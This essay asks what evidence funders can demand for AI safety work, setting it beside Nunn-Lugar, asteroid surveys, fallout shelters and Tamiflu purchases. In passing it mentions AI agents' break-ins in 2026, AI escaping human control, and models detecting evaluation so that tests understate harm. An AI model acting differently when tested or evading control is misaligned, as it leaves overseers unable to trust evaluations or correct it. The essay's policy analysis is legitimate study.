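The frequency of AI catastrophes is unknown, as it is for smallpox attacks, nuclear theft and nuclear war, but not for asteroid impacts. Nunn-Lugar is therefore a much closer precedent than the asteroid surveys. It is also a less comfortable one, because after two decades nobody could say how many thefts it had prevented. The table's cells on testing matter more than those on frequency, because testing is where AI differs most from Nunn-Lugar, and that difference makes missing evidence harder to excuse for AI safety.

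### No record to extrapolate from

Astronomers can calculate asteroid risk from data on smaller impacts. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that enough data of this kind will bring people to the same estimate, whatever their initial estimates were, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

Data on AI don't yet bring people's estimates together in this way. Suppose one person sees a 1% chance that advanced AI will escape human control and another sees a 10% chance. If both think a break-in by AI agents is three times as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't, one break-in raises their estimates to about 3% and 25%, and several more would bring them close together. But if the sceptic thinks break-ins are equally likely either way, because they come from careless test set-ups, no number of them will change his estimate. People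 disagreed in much this way about the incidents of 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 to show how widely informed people's estimates can differ. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. Estimates from the top quarter of the experts and the bottom quarter of the forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Those forecasts are four years old, but newer ones would have the same weakness.

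A good track record on ordinary questions would not show whom to trust about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse than a perfect forecaster. They assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone makes.

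Freitas Groff (2023) tried to supply the missing record by collecting benchmarks for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's resources from several reference classes, meaning sets of comparable events. Narayanan and Kapoor reject reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution because they provide no evidence about whether people could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to them by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts at least show who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress, so the remaining dispute is whether people who predict progress well can also predict extinction well.

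The best reply to the objection is that nuclear war has no usable record either, and Congress acted in 1991 without one. But nobody doubted that nuclear weapons existed or what they would do, whereas people still disagree about whether an AI system able to defeat human control will exist and whether it would try to. The break-ins of 2026 made this difference between the two cases smaller but did not remove it.

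Advocates can also answer that the probability only has to pass a low threshold. Thorstad objects in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that anyone can invent endless scenarios with enormous stakes, and that most of them deserve a probability close to zero, so even a small probability needs supporting evidence. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replied that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Chappell's arithmetic is right, but a funder still needs a reason to believe the probability is as high as 1%.

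Shulman and Thornley's proposal to spend $10 billion on AI safety would break even, on their cautious assumptions, at a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a catastrophe this decade. The spending averts a catastrophe only if AI becomes capable of causing one, AI would cause one without the extra work, researchers find a remedy, and companies adopt it. If each of these four steps has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the total chance is 1 in 10,000 and the money is well spent. At 1 in 20 per step, the total is 1 in 160,000, which is too low to break even.

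### Testing something that keeps changing

The physics governing the asteroid Dimorphos will be the same in 2050, but a safeguard that works on this year's AI model may fail on next year's. A model may also respond to being tested. A commenter on Mathers's post pointed out that astronomers don't have this problem with asteroids. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the harm the models would cause in real use. The researchers call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc".

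Terrorists switch targets and the Soviet Union could add missiles, so AI is not the only hazard that can adapt. But officials' estimates of benefit were least reliable for shelters and security rules, which makes these measures weak precedents for AI safety.

AI is in one respect far easier to study than the hazards in the government precedents, because researchers can copy a model, put both copies in the same situation, give only one a safeguard and compare what they do. This almost removes what Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that researchers can't observe the same subject both with and without a treatment. Models behave partly at random, so one pair of runs is weak evidence, but researchers can run hundreds of pairs and repeat them when a new model arrives.

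This answers the objection that the technology changes too quickly to study, but it also weakens the argument's conclusion. When a few hundred test runs would show whether a safeguard halves a common kind of misbehaviour, a developer who doesn't do them is like the officials who bought Tamiflu without reading the trial reports.

However many tests researchers run, they can safely test a safeguard only on models that could not cause a catastrophe if it failed. They must then assume that the results hold for models that could. British officials made the same kind of assumption about Tamiflu in a pandemic, but the step from today's models to much more capable ones is probably larger than theirs.

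### When safety work speeds up the danger

Unlike searching for asteroids, some AI safety research might bring the danger closer, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts customers and investment. One commenter on Mathers's post noted widespread disagreement about whether work to accelerate "safe" AI raises or lowers the risk.

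Suppose a line of research cuts the chance that a powerful system causes a catastrophe by a share r, but raises the chance that companies build such a system before they can control it by a share a. The overall risk falls only if

(1 − r) × (1 + a) < 1, or a < r ÷ (1 − r)

If the research makes each system 10% safer, it does net harm once it makes early arrival more than about 11% likelier. The same formula gives the 53% threshold for fallout shelters, which would have cut deaths by about a third. Because the expected benefit of the research is smaller, it leaves little margin for error, much less than shelters had.

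Some older programmes also risked backfiring. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for small Solar System body) discusses the worry that a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it. As with research on dangerous pathogens, this risk does not disqualify AI safety work, but a funder cannot assume that the worst outcome is wasted money. The risk also varies by project. Studying how models evade monitoring seems less likely to speed up AI development than finding cheaper ways to train them to be helpful.

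It is also harder to say what would happen without the funding in AI safety. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building products, so there is no clear baseline without safety work. Critics of Nunn-Lugar similarly asked whether Russia would have scrapped the submarines anyway. A funder should expect to make more difference by supporting research that companies have no commercial reason to do.

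### Which demands survive

Under the government precedents, AI safety work does not need a trial showing that it reduces the number of catastrophes. Nor does it need a historical frequency, since governments reasonably acted against nuclear theft without one. It still needs any evidence that somebody could reasonably collect.

Funders can still ask for randomized comparisons where the outcome is common, and for the results of tests companies have already done. They can ask researchers to write down each step between a project and a prevented catastrophe, to mark which steps anyone has tested, and to name in advance a result that would make them stop. They can also ask whether the work might speed up development. Researchers with an exploratory grant may have little to report on these points at first, but the grant's backers can say what they expect to learn.

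Regulation needs more evidence, because it burdens people who may reject the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor aim their objection mainly at restrictions on AI development, which they think a government cannot justify with a probability it cannot explain. A Finnish writer makes a similar distinction in a 2026 post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. The writer accepts preparing for hypothetical AI threats as part of Finland's general crisis planning, which is cheap and useful in many emergencies, but wants much stronger evidence before drastic action aimed at AI alone. It is sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, but not for measures just because they are specific to AI. For example, a requirement to report serious AI incidents is specific to AI but imposes little burden.

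The post also argues that money spent on AI safety could go to causes with better evidence. A commenter replied that a cause with more rigorous evidence is not necessarily a better use of money, though it is reasonable to shrink very uncertain estimates before comparing them. How far to shrink them is a judgement that the precedents cannot settle.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk from AI is negligible. A reader replied that policies should also help on balance if the risk is high. Incident reporting would probably pass both tests, but if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a government that adopts only measures this cheap will do far too little.
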